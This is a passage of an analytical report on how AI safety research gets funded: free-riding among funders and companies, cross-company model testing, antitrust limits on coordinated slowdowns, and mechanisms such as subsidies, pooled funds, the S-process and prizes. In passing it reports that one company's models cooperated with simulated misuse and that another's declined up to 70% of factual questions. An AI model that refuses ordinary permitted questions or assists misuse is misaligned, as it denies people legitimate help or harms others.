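A shortage of grantmakers is probably the best-supported alternative explanation. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact. According to the bulletin, Coefficient has 43 grantmaking staff on AI-focused teams, so $1 billion a year comes to about $23 million each. If a $100,000 project takes nearly as long to investigate as a $10 million one, a busy grantmaker will tend to choose the larger project, which is usually more established.

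Coefficient's public grant lists fit this explanation. The average grant was about $1.8 million in 2025 and $3.3 million in 2026 so far, even though the lists omit some of the largest new grants. The 2026 average may fall as Coefficient adds older grants to the database. The explanation also calls for some caution because funders would more readily admit to being short of staff than to waiting for someone else to pay.

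There may also be too few good proposals, although this seems to have become less of a problem. Mowshowitz saw few great opportunities as an evaluator in 2021 but many in 2024, according to *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. In 2026, Mowshowitz would have been happy to see the chosen projects receive vastly more money than the round had. Another 2026 programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the programme's $1 million was enough for 33 projects. However, researchers are unlikely to write proposals for an agenda they expect nobody to fund, so a lack of proposals can result from the lack of a first funder.

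Funders may also turn down an agenda because they all doubt it, not because they are free-riding on one another's trials. Mowshowitz expects new donors to put much of their money into safe, easily explained choices and into cautious organisations that make correlated mistakes. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that many donors rely on the same few advisers. Longview's public fund, which is now closing, looked for projects whose case would appeal to a wide range of donors, a test that a speculative agenda would often fail.

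Deferring to others is a different kind of free-riding, since a funder that copies a respected adviser avoids the work of forming its own opinion. If most funders do this, the field has little independent judgement, and one adviser's mistake can leave an agenda without support. An agreement to share the cost of trials would not correct the mistake, because the funders would all still believe the agenda was a poor bet.

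Finally, funders hold back when they think the work could do harm. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and risks were disputed. Habryka, who considers the fund too risk-averse, says in the conversation with Chen that it also blocked fast grants to about 25 advocacy organisations. Concern about harm explains caution over political advocacy better than it explains a shortage of money for technical work such as the search for a corrigible design.

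### What would show that funders are waiting?

Nobody has measured how much AI safety funders free-ride on one another. Their grants are consistent with all of these explanations, and several may be true at once. Each explanation predicts a different response when one funder announces a first trial of an agenda. A funder that was waiting for results would respond only to the outcome, while one that had hoped someone else would pay would immediately spend its money elsewhere. A funder that defers to others might invest in the agenda too as soon as the trial is announced, and one that lacked staff would probably not respond at all.

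Researchers could look for these patterns in Trace, a Manifund database of more than 4,900 AI safety grants from over 800 funders, but it has large gaps. For example, it itemises only 9% of the estimated giving of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It also tracks the grants funders made, while most evidence of waiting would be in the proposals they declined or postponed. Funders could provide that evidence by recording, when they turn down a promising proposal, whether they would have funded it had they known nobody else would.

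## Do AI companies wait for one another to test safety methods?

AI companies have little reason to wait for one another to test safety methods that also improve their own products, and several have worked on such methods at the same time. Waiting is more likely for expensive exploratory research that rivals could copy as soon as it succeeded. Nobody has measured how common waiting is, and companies do not list their research projects the way many foundations list their grants.

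### How a company's incentives differ from a foundation's

A company's safe option is product work, or a safety method it already knows how to use. Exploring a new method takes researchers and computing power away from both. The company may also lose a selling point when competitors learn from its results, whereas a foundation loses nothing when another foundation builds on work it paid for.

A company that tests a safety method keeps part of the gain. A model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, a good safety record attracts business customers and staff, and a better way to detect misuse may make it cheaper to comply with regulation.

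Much of the remaining benefit goes to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, which harm people who may never have used the system that made them. Companies may therefore invest too little in research to reduce such harm, while a foundation that exists to protect the public counts the benefit in full.

A serious accident at one AI company could turn customers and governments against all of them, so each gains when its rivals become safer. Companies therefore have reason to publish safety methods that work, but also to hope that someone else will develop them.

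### Copied, secret and company-specific methods

A company's willingness to explore depends on who can use a method once it works. Suppose that five companies each give up 1 by spending a year on an untested method, and that a good method produces a breakthrough once every five company-years on average. After a breakthrough, the method saves each company that uses it 20 through fewer failures and easier compliance. A company deciding alone stops exploring when its expected gain from another year no longer exceeds the 1 it gives up. It reaches that point when the probability it assigns to the method being good falls to 1 / (0.2 × its own gain from a breakthrough). The table applies this rule and Wu's version for the case where rivals lose.

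| After a breakthrough | Gain to the discoverer | Gain to each rival | Cut-off when companies decide separately | Cut-off that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy the published method | 20 | 20 | 25% | 5% |
| Rivals copy it, but the discoverer also gains 15 in reputation | 35 | 20 | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| The method stays secret, and the discoverer takes customers worth 10 from each rival | 60 | −10 | 7.1–8.3% | 25% |
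| The method works only in the discoverer's systems | 20 | 0 | 25% | 25% |

If rivals can copy the method, free-riding is so severe that no company would start exploring if it thought the method had a 25% chance of working, although together they should continue until that chance fell to 5%. If they also gain reputation, they are in the same position as the five funders in the main example, who abandon good agendas half the time.

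Secrecy makes companies explore more, because two-thirds of the discoverer's gain comes from its rivals. Each will keep exploring down to 7.1% if the others do, since one of them might otherwise find the method first. But under secrecy only one company uses a method that would be worth 100 to all five. The companies may also repeat one another's failures, as in the earlier models of hidden results.

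Companies gain nothing by waiting for a rival to test a method that works only inside the rival's systems, such as a monitor built around its internal software. With such methods, each company explores as much as would maximise the companies' joint profit. Few methods are entirely specific to one company, because a company can often use a rival's general idea even if it has to rebuild the details.

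These cut-offs leave out benefits to the public. If all five companies used the published method and this also prevented harm worth 100 to other people, exploration would be worthwhile until the belief fell to 2.5%. If a law made each company pay for its own share of that harm, a breakthrough would be worth 40 to each company instead of 20, and they would stop exploring at 12.5%. Liability would help considerably, but each company would still ignore the gains to its rivals and their users.

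A company that succeeds can also choose whether to publish. In the example, keeping the method secret is worth 60 to the company, and publishing it is worth 35, including the gain in reputation. The company would publish only if its rivals' use of the method brought it at least another 25, perhaps by making an industry-wide scandal less likely.

### Do economic models of AI companies predict waiting?

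*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents the model closest to this question. In it, companies choose when to deploy an AI system. Some may delay to learn from their rivals' experience, and too few then enter the market. If being first is valuable enough, they may instead deploy too early. The paper finds that premature deployment is more likely when companies have similar technology, even though they can then learn more from a rival's experience.

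In that model, the experiment is the deployment itself, so a company that waits may be protecting its users. Waiting for someone else to test a safety method doesn't protect users in this way, and may leave the company without a better method when it does deploy.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest less than that amount, because its customers do not pay it for everything they gain. This possible underinvestment matters for research agendas because a fundamental method such as a corrigible design would probably have to come from the companies that train the models. Even the product companies may invest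 too little for the public's benefit, since the industry's most profitable level of safety need not be the best for everyone else.

AI companies seem to have reasons both to wait for one another to test safety methods and to test their own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply, because it has large upfront costs and benefits companies that did not pay for it. This argument is based on economic findings about research in general, not on data about AI companies. Competition for customers and the threat of regulation encourage companies to do safety research, but mainly on methods whose benefits customers or regulators can see.

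Companies are therefore more likely to explore interpretability probes than a corrigible design. A probe that detects misuse can go into a product within months, while a corrigible design might take many years, bring in no revenue meanwhile, and be easy for others to copy from a single paper. Regulation could widen this gap if it required particular established tests, because a company would then get no credit for trying something new.

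### What companies publish and copy

The largest American developers publish a lot of safety research, and their rivals use it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Anthropic and Google later used the technique for their own chatbots. In 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Google researchers tested a related use of AI feedback in 2023 and found that it worked about as well as human feedback.

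Both techniques also made chatbots more useful or cheaper to train, so these cases mostly show that companies will explore safety methods that also benefit their products. Sparse autoencoders are a better test because they had less obvious commercial value. These tools break a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. Anthropic reported promising results on a small model in 2023. Between May and July 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published work on much larger versions. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and said it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

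So three rivals explored the same agenda at once and in public, which is hard to reconcile with much free-riding. Anthropic's early results may have encouraged the other two, as in models where good news arrives gradually. Google DeepMind also told its competitors about a disappointing result, whereas a company that cared only about winning would have let them keep spending. However, papers show only the research that companies chose to reveal, so they would not show an agenda that every company avoided or that several abandoned in secret.

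Companies may conceal research because it can reveal how advanced their models are. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that can warn others once it has evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders prepare, but a rival may take it as a sign of progress and invest sooner. More advanced companies lose more from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying companies to report produces more warnings, but also makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce that reaction.

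A paper on controlling a new capability could have the same effect as a warning, because it suggests that the company already has a model with that capability. If so, the companies with the most relevant experience may publish the least, even when they don't mind sharing the safety method.

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research or how many people work on it. The figures would also be hard to compare, because improving a model's refusals could count as either safety or product work. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Felstead (2026) recounts in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Leike's complaint was that safety work was losing out to product work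 within OpenAI, which does not suggest that the company was waiting for another company's results.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a factual accuracy test, which kept their error rate low but made them less useful.

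An exchange like this makes free-riding harder than publication does, because each company gets the other's help only by giving its own. It also lets a company find weaknesses that its own tests miss. But the exercise covered only models already public, although early testing would be most useful for unreleased ones. Felstead suggests that the companies may have feared legal trouble if they shared unreleased models.

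According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at security risks that arise before a model's release. A prize changes the incentive to act in the same way as the reputation gain in the table, because only those who act receive it.

### Joint funds and outside research

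Companies have also pooled money for research by others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with "$10 million+". Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters, along with Jaan Tallinn and three foundations. The fund distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025. By November 2026 it had announced no new grants for almost a year, and it appears to be winding down. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, says the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects addressing urgent bottlenecks, so the fund is unlikely to support a speculative agenda.

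The whole fund is less than 2% of what the thirteen funders in the last section gave in 2025 alone, and some of it came from philanthropists. Its small size is consistent with each company hoping that others will pay for research open to all, but is only weak evidence of this, because companies do most of their safety research themselves and support other outside programmes.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business back Britain's Alignment Project, which does not publish how much each backer contributes. Google DeepMind joined four other funders in a 2026 call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, worth up to $10 million in total. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million of its own money.

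Nvidia made a much larger commitment in October 2026, when it pledged computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that could use the results, so it can gain from a safety method whichever of them adopts it, much as a dominant funder captures most of the benefit of a discovery. The commitment also promotes Nvidia's hardware, which probably costs the company less to supply than the stated value.

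Some companies share tools instead of money. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others formed the Open Secure AI Alliance and promised to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Sharing a finished tool saves others from rebuilding it, but does not give anyone more reason to explore a research agenda that may fail.

### Sharing research and agreeing to slow down

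Companies say they are waiting for one another to slow down. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is weak evidence about whether Anthropic waits for them to test safety methods, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals the lead, whereas one that publishes a safety method gives them information.

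Self-interest can sometimes lead AI companies to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose a speed of development, from pausing to racing. In the model, equally capable companies both pause while they are not too far above a safety threshold, but race once they are far above it.

US antitrust law treats joint research and agreed slowdowns differently. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could condemn an agreed pause in the same way, because the companies would be limiting what they produce. Safety might not be a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected that argument from an engineering association that had banned competitive bidding and claimed that price competition would endanger the public. These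 rules apply to agreements, so they would not cover a company that pauses alone. Monitoring and penalties would make a joint pause more effective, but they would also help to prove that the companies had agreed to it.

Joint research carries less antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of a qualifying research venture against its harms, and may limit damages to the actual loss instead of tripling it. The act does not cover agreements to restrict output.

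The best-known legal challenge concerns an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Four chatbot subscribers filed the case on 18 September 2026, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. They allege that the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin work. The leaders' public support for a slowdown does not necessarily mean they agreed to carry one out.

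The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not name the experts or say how many answered. The question was about slowing or coordinating releases, so the answers are not evidence that experts see a problem with sharing safety research.

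Legal fears can still discourage such sharing. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) says that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts at rivals, and that official advice often takes months. The head of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that its members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). They had not discussed how to counter it. The article comes from members of a group that advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is serious. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

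The bill, introduced in July 2026, would protect companies that share information or help one another with listed risks. One listed risk is a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, so the bill could cover some research on corrigible designs. It would also protect coordinated delays if the companies told the Justice Department first. Companies would have to prove they acted in good faith. The Trump administration has been less receptive to a broad exemption for a slowdown, calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

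A company can publish its own findings without an agreement with its rivals, so antitrust law does not explain why it would keep them secret. The law is a greater obstacle to the arrangements that reduce free-riding in the models. If companies took turns testing a research agenda, or each tested a different one, they would be agreeing on how much research each would do. A regulator might see a promise not to duplicate a rival's work as a promise not to compete. A joint project that left every company free to continue its own research would avoid this problem, but each could then cut back its own work and rely on the joint project.

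A slowdown could also increase exploration by giving research more time to produce results. In the earlier example, funders who expected powerful AI to arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year were too impatient to explore separately. If a slowdown reduced that rate to 0.1, their discount rate would halve to 20% and they would explore for 1.4 funder-years. That is far below the efficient 6.9, because each funder would still ignore the others' gains.

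## Which forms of coordination would increase exploration?

Funders explore more when an agreement lowers the cost of going first, raises the reward for succeeding, or commits everyone to pay before any results come in. The effect of sharing information is less certain, because a funder that sees more of what others are doing can also more easily wait for their results instead of exploring. AI safety funders have tried several forms of coordination since 2019, but nobody has measured how much extra exploration any of them produced.

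### Paying part of the pioneer's cost

In the five-funder example, nobody will explore without help at beliefs between 1/7 (about 14%) and 1/23 (about 4%), although the group would gain if somebody did. A pioneer would give up 1 − 3p a year and expect a benefit of 4p. If the other funders cover a share σ of its cost, the pioneer is just willing to explore when (1 − σ)(1 − 3p) = 4p. The smallest share that works is therefore

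σ = 1 − 4p / (1 − 3p)

| Belief | Pioneer's cost per year | Smallest share the others must cover | Payment by each of the other four | Expected benefit to each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% (1/7) | 0.57 | 0% | 0 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 43% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 6% | 0.82 | 71% | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 4.3% (1/23) | 0.87 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

At a belief of 10%, the other funders get a benefit worth more than five times what they pay. At a belief of 1/23, each of the five funders pays a fifth of the cost and just breaks even, so the subsidy should end there.

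Suppose the pioneer explores without a breakthrough as its belief falls from 1/7 to 1/23. It does 6.5 funder-years of exploration at a total cost of 4.9, of which the others pay 2.7. If they instead paid a flat 80% from the starting belief of 25%, they would get the same amount of exploration but pay 5.1, partly for work that a lone funder would have done anyway. A subsidy therefore costs less for the same exploration if it starts late and rises as failures accumulate.

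However, the others must know how hopeful the pioneer is to set the rate, and a pioneer can get more money by claiming to be less hopeful. Besanko, Tong and Wu (2018) study how a government agency should subsidise research that may turn out to be impossible. According to *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, they find that the agency can design a subsidy that overcomes free-riding if public money has no cost beyond the amount spent. If raising the money through taxes does further damage to the economy, some free-riding remains and companies explore at less than full speed, even under the subsidy that best guards against too little research.

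Nuclear News' *GAIN makes diverse selections for its third round of awards this year* (2026) describes a US nuclear technology programme that gives companies vouchers to use national laboratories if they bear at least 20% of the cost. That minimum happens to equal the pioneer's share at 1/23. The requirement discourages companies from proposing work they don't believe in, but they can contribute in kind, so a generous valuation of staff time could make their real share smaller.

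### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Funders can also free-ride on one another's subsidies. At a belief of 10%, a single funder could pay the whole 0.30 that the pioneer needs and still gain, but it would prefer another funder to pay. Below about 9%, the whole subsidy exceeds any one funder's gain, so at least two must contribute.

Funders can coordinate through an assurance contract, in which each pledges an amount that it owes only if total pledges reach a stated target. No funder then risks spending money on a project that the others leave unfinished.

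The number of funders a contract requires affects each funder's incentive to join. At a belief of 6%, a year of exploration costs 0.82 and is worth 0.24 to each funder, so at least four must share the cost for all of them to gain. If the contract requires all five, each pays 0.16 and knows that its own refusal would end the project. If it requires only four, each of those pays 0.21, and every funder would rather be the fifth, which benefits without paying. Requiring all five removes this incentive to free-ride, but it also lets one pessimistic funder stop a project that the other four would have paid for.

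Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that others gave $10 million. The condition may have made little difference, because the launch post already listed more than $14 million in tentative contributions from other funders. Such an offer affects other donors only if they believe that the money really would go elsewhere if they did not contribute.

In a matching pledge, the funder adds a fixed amount for each dollar that others give, up to a limit, with no target. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund began offering matches at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars per outside dollar. At these rates, the match covers a third, a half and three-quarters of a project's cost. If matches covered the same shares of a pioneer's cost in the example, the pioneer would explore until its belief fell to 11%, 9% and 5% respectively.

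Matches made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended that year. Some may not have brought in new money. For example, the fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, including a $719,000 match. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025, so it probably found the outside donations easily. The fund also gave applicants a boost in its evaluation if they accepted a match, which makes sense only if the match attracts money that would otherwise have gone to something less useful. Lightcone Commons has dropped the automatic boost and lets evaluators judge whether a match adds anything.

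### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, several funders contribute money that is allocated through a single process. If allocations are based on the gains to all the funders, the fund will explore as much as a cooperating group would. Paying in advance also prevents individual funders from withdrawing after early failures. In the five-funder example, each would contribute two years' budget at the start, for a total equal to the efficient ten funder-years.

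Getting funders to join is harder. The following table shows the expected return per funder, starting from a belief of 25%.

| Arrangement | Funders in the pool | Funder outside the pool |
|---|---|---|
| All five join | 1.309 | – |
| Four join and one stays out | 1.283 | 1.385 |
| No pool (symmetric equilibrium) | – | 1.115 |

A funder that expects the other four to go ahead does better by staying out and using their results. But if the pool forms only when all five join, a funder that refuses gets 1.115 instead of 1.309. An assurance contract could therefore help create a pool as well as pay for a single project.

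The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, is the main government-run example of joint funding in AI safety. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, its backers include charitable funders and competing AI companies. The companies can fund the same research without agreeing on what each will do in its own laboratory, which should reduce antitrust risk. But individual contributions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a backer gives a fair share or a token amount, and other funders would find it hard to make their gifts conditional on those contributions.

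Funders can also pool their efforts on a single topic. In 2026, the foundations Astralis and Macroscopic collaborated on a call for proposals about how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes a budget of around $10 million and a plan to make final decisions within eight weeks. A joint call is easier to arrange than a permanent pool, but it doesn't commit the funders to continue if the first grants produce little.

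### How the S-process works

Evaluators can share a fund without agreeing on how to spend it. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which lets several evaluators, known as recommenders, direct parts of the same budget.

1. Applicants ask for one of the fund's fast Speculation Grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund guidance says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
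2. For each application they assess, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve falls as the project gets more money.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
4. The software has recommenders take turns allocating money, each to the project where they think the next dollar would do the most good.
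5. Recommenders look at the simulated grants, discuss their disagreements and revise their curves. They vote on which topics to discuss, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains.
6. The funder adjusts the results and decides the final amounts.

Under these rules, one enthusiastic recommender can fund an agenda that all the others would reject, so the process suits speculative work better than a committee vote does. In 2025, for example, almost all of the $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organization, came from one of the round's three groups of recommenders.

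The process also includes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which makes grants based on the average of all the recommenders' curves. This favours projects that many recommenders like at least a little. It gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 but provided nearly three-quarters of FAR.AI's recommendation. Its share of the total rose from 10% in 2025 to 16% in the main round of 2026.

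### Delays and disputes in 2026

The 2026 round distributed more money than any before it, but the workload was hard to manage. Recommenders had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 the year before. Applications closed on 22 April, and the fund announced its recommendations more than five months later, on 30 September. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of the recommenders complains of unreliable software, long applications, and a workload well above the promised 30 hours, but thinks the process still achieves more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

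The essay also says that recommenders paid too little attention to which projects other funders, especially Good Ventures, would support anyway. A process that coordinates its own recommenders may therefore still duplicate or displace outside funding. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that some of the criticisms were wrong. For example, it said that recommenders only had to form opinions on 50 proposals and could divide up the work.

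The most serious dispute was over who made the final decision on grants. The company can refuse to handle a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. Early messages to recommenders suggested that the outside organisations on its 2026 advisory panel could also approve or veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a miscommunication. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that the company had not handled some grants that recommenders wanted. Three days after announcing the results, the fund withdrew another recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

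Some of these problems are typical of a new process, but they also show a drawback of joint allocation. Grants worth $63 million all depended on one timetable, and a disagreement about advocacy groups left many applicants uncertain. If the recommenders had been separate funders, a dispute at one would not have delayed grants from the others.

### Rewarding the person who goes first

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers Speculation Grants partly because its main round is slow. The people who approve these grants, called Speculators, each have a budget and can commit money from it in as little as a week. Each budget then grows or shrinks with the quality of the Speculator's choices (SFF, *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, 2025).

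In the fund's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute, leaving $150,000. If the recommendation for the institute in the next main round is more than $50,000, the fund pays only the difference. If it is less, the institute keeps the $50,000. The recommenders also judge the early grant's value relative to the best dollar in the round, and in this example they put it at $33,000. Tallinn provides enough money to multiply all such valuations by three, so Alice's budget rises by $99,000, to $249,000.

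With that multiplier, a Speculator recovers the cost of a grant if recommenders think it did a third as much good per dollar as the best grant. A Speculator could break even if recommenders later consider two out of three projects worthless, as long as they consider the third as good as anything in the round. The multiplier is not guaranteed, though. Tallinn sets the total for each round, so one Speculator's success can reduce what another gets back.

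This is close to the subsidy a pioneer needs, because Speculators lose little by going first if others later agree with them. However, recommenders judge the grants at the next round, often before the research has produced results. A Speculator who wants a larger budget therefore has an incentive to fund what the recommenders will like, which may differ from what will eventually work. Of the roughly $7.7 million that Speculators had given to organisations recommended in the 2025 round, only about $0.6 million exceeded what the recommenders thought right. That may reflect good judgement or similar tastes, and the figures leave out organisations that received a Speculation Grant but no later recommendation.

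### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons uses a similar method but is open to any donor who gives at least $100,000 a year. Funders rank projects, evaluators, or both. When two funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. This addresses the giver's dilemma, in which each donor hides its plans hoping that another will pay.

Suppose funder A has $3 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, while funder B has $1 million and wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and B pays the remaining $50,000, so each pays $75,000. If B had pretended to have no interest, A would have paid the full $100,000 and B could have added $50,000 outside the platform, saving $25,000 while the project received the same amount. The rule makes cooperation easier, but it still depends on honesty, reputation and funders' ability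 to notice when someone is gaming it.

Before a round ends, every funder sees the proposed grants. If one changes its plans, the others can change theirs. The grants go ahead only when every funder has approved them, which gives funders much the same protection as an assurance contract. A funder that then fails to pay within two months cannot take part again.

The platform also lets funders appoint "direct grantors", who can pay a project immediately. If the next round allocates money to that project, the first part of that money repays the grantor. Funders can partly reimburse grants that narrowly miss an allocation, so a reasonable gamble need not use up the grantor's whole budget.

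A funder on Lightcone Commons that relies on an evaluator it already trusts may need only two or three hours for a round, compared with about 50 if it assesses projects itself. The platform charges up to 5%, including 2% for the evaluators. It has also been faster than the Survival and Flourishing Fund so far. At least one applicant had its result ten weeks after applications closed, while the fund's 2026 main round took 23 weeks. According to the platform's website, funders have now decided the first round's grants.

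In a field short of grantmakers, saving their time may matter more than preventing free-riding. Lightcone Commons is better at settling who pays now than at keeping funders committed later, because funders can leave between rounds. A funder can drop an agenda after early failures and wait to see what the others find.

### When everyone relies on the same judges

The main objection to shared processes is that they can make funders think alike. Suppose each of five funders has an independent 20% chance of liking an unusual agenda. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one supports it is 67%. If they all follow one adviser, the chance falls to 20%, and if they decide by majority vote, it falls to 6%. A pool could therefore correct free-riding and still fund fewer new agendas than the funders would separately.

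The S-process and Lightcone Commons avoid majority votes, but they draw on some of the same people. Five of the 15 evaluators the bulletin lists for Lightcone Commons were also publicly named Speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Lightcone Commons evaluators can see one another's rankings by default, and the Fund's recommenders revise their views after discussion. Discussion corrects mistakes, but it can also persuade an agenda's only supporter to give up on it too soon.

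Funders could reduce this risk by collecting independent judgements before any discussion, and by guaranteeing each evaluator some money that the others cannot redirect. Some funders should also stay outside the shared process, so that applicants it rejects can apply elsewhere. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz, an evaluator for both platforms, presents Lightcone Commons as a complement to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, not a replacement.

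Independence is less desirable when a project could do serious harm, because one over-optimistic evaluator is enough to get it funded. For such projects, it makes more sense to ask outsiders for advice, as long as everyone knows beforehand whether the advice is binding. Lightcone Commons, by contrast, gives nobody a veto over another funder's grants. This protects unpopular agendas but leaves each funder responsible for judging the danger.

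### Prizes

A prize raises the reward for success instead of lowering the cost of trying. In the five-funder example, a pioneer with a belief of 10% would explore if the others promised it 15 for a breakthrough. With a 2% chance of a breakthrough each year, the prize would cost them an expected 0.30 a year, the same as the subsidy. To keep the pioneer exploring until its belief fell to 1/23, they would have to promise 80, which is everything they stand to gain.

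Sponsors of a prize don't have to monitor spending or pay for failures. However, they must define success in advance, and researchers must find the money to work until they achieve it. The prize for inspections between AI companies, mentioned earlier, meets both conditions fairly well, because an inspection is easy to recognise and the companies are rich. Tallinn is providing at least $5 million and will add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. If the others give $10 million, the prize reaches its $20 million maximum. A prize for a corrigible design would be much harder to judge, and most people working on the problem could not afford years without pay.

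The rules of a contest also affect how long people keep trying. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) examines how a sponsor with a fixed prize should run a contest when nobody knows whether the goal is achievable. Giving the whole prize to the first person to succeed and announcing the success immediately is better than changing only one of these rules. But the sponsor can sometimes do better by changing both, keeping successes secret until a deadline and dividing the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by then.

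Suppose five research teams start with a 25% belief that an agenda is good and compete for a prize of 35. Each team spends 1 a year, and a good agenda produces a success every five team-years on average. Without discounting, the model gives these results.

| Rules | Exploration if nobody succeeds (team-years) | Good agendas missed |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes the prize, success announced at once | 3.5 | 50% |
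| First to succeed takes the prize, success kept secret | 2.9 | 56% |
| Equal shares, successes kept secret until the deadline | 5.5 | 33% |

When success is secret and the first team to succeed takes the whole prize, teams worry that a rival has already won. Sharing the prize removes much of that worry, because a team that succeeds later still gets something. Each team also sees only its own failures, so it stays hopeful for longer. However, teams may keep working after one of them has solved the problem, and nobody else can use the solution until it is released.

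### Dividing the work

Funders can sometimes solve the problem without transferring money. In the earlier pilot study, the cost was 1 and the expected benefit to each of two funders was 0.8, so neither would pay for it alone. If there are two such pilots, the funders can agree to run one each. Each then spends 1 and expects a benefit of 1.6.

A standing division of responsibilities extends this idea. One funder might take interpretability and another corrigible design, so that neither can assume the other will handle its agenda. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact made such an arrangement in September 2026. According to the bulletin, Coefficient closed its programme for people moving into careers in the field, gave BlueDot a grant to take over the work, and now directs applicants there. Without the grant, BlueDot would have had to bear the cost alone.

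Assigning a research agenda to one funder settles who should pay for it, but that funder would still stop exploring at the point where it would stop if it were acting alone, unless it has promised to continue or the others share its cost. Under rotation, the funder with the last turn has the same incentive to stop. An agenda may also be neglected if its funder loses interest, so responsibility should lapse after a period without grants, much as an oil company loses a licence if it does not drill.

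### Reserved exploration budgets

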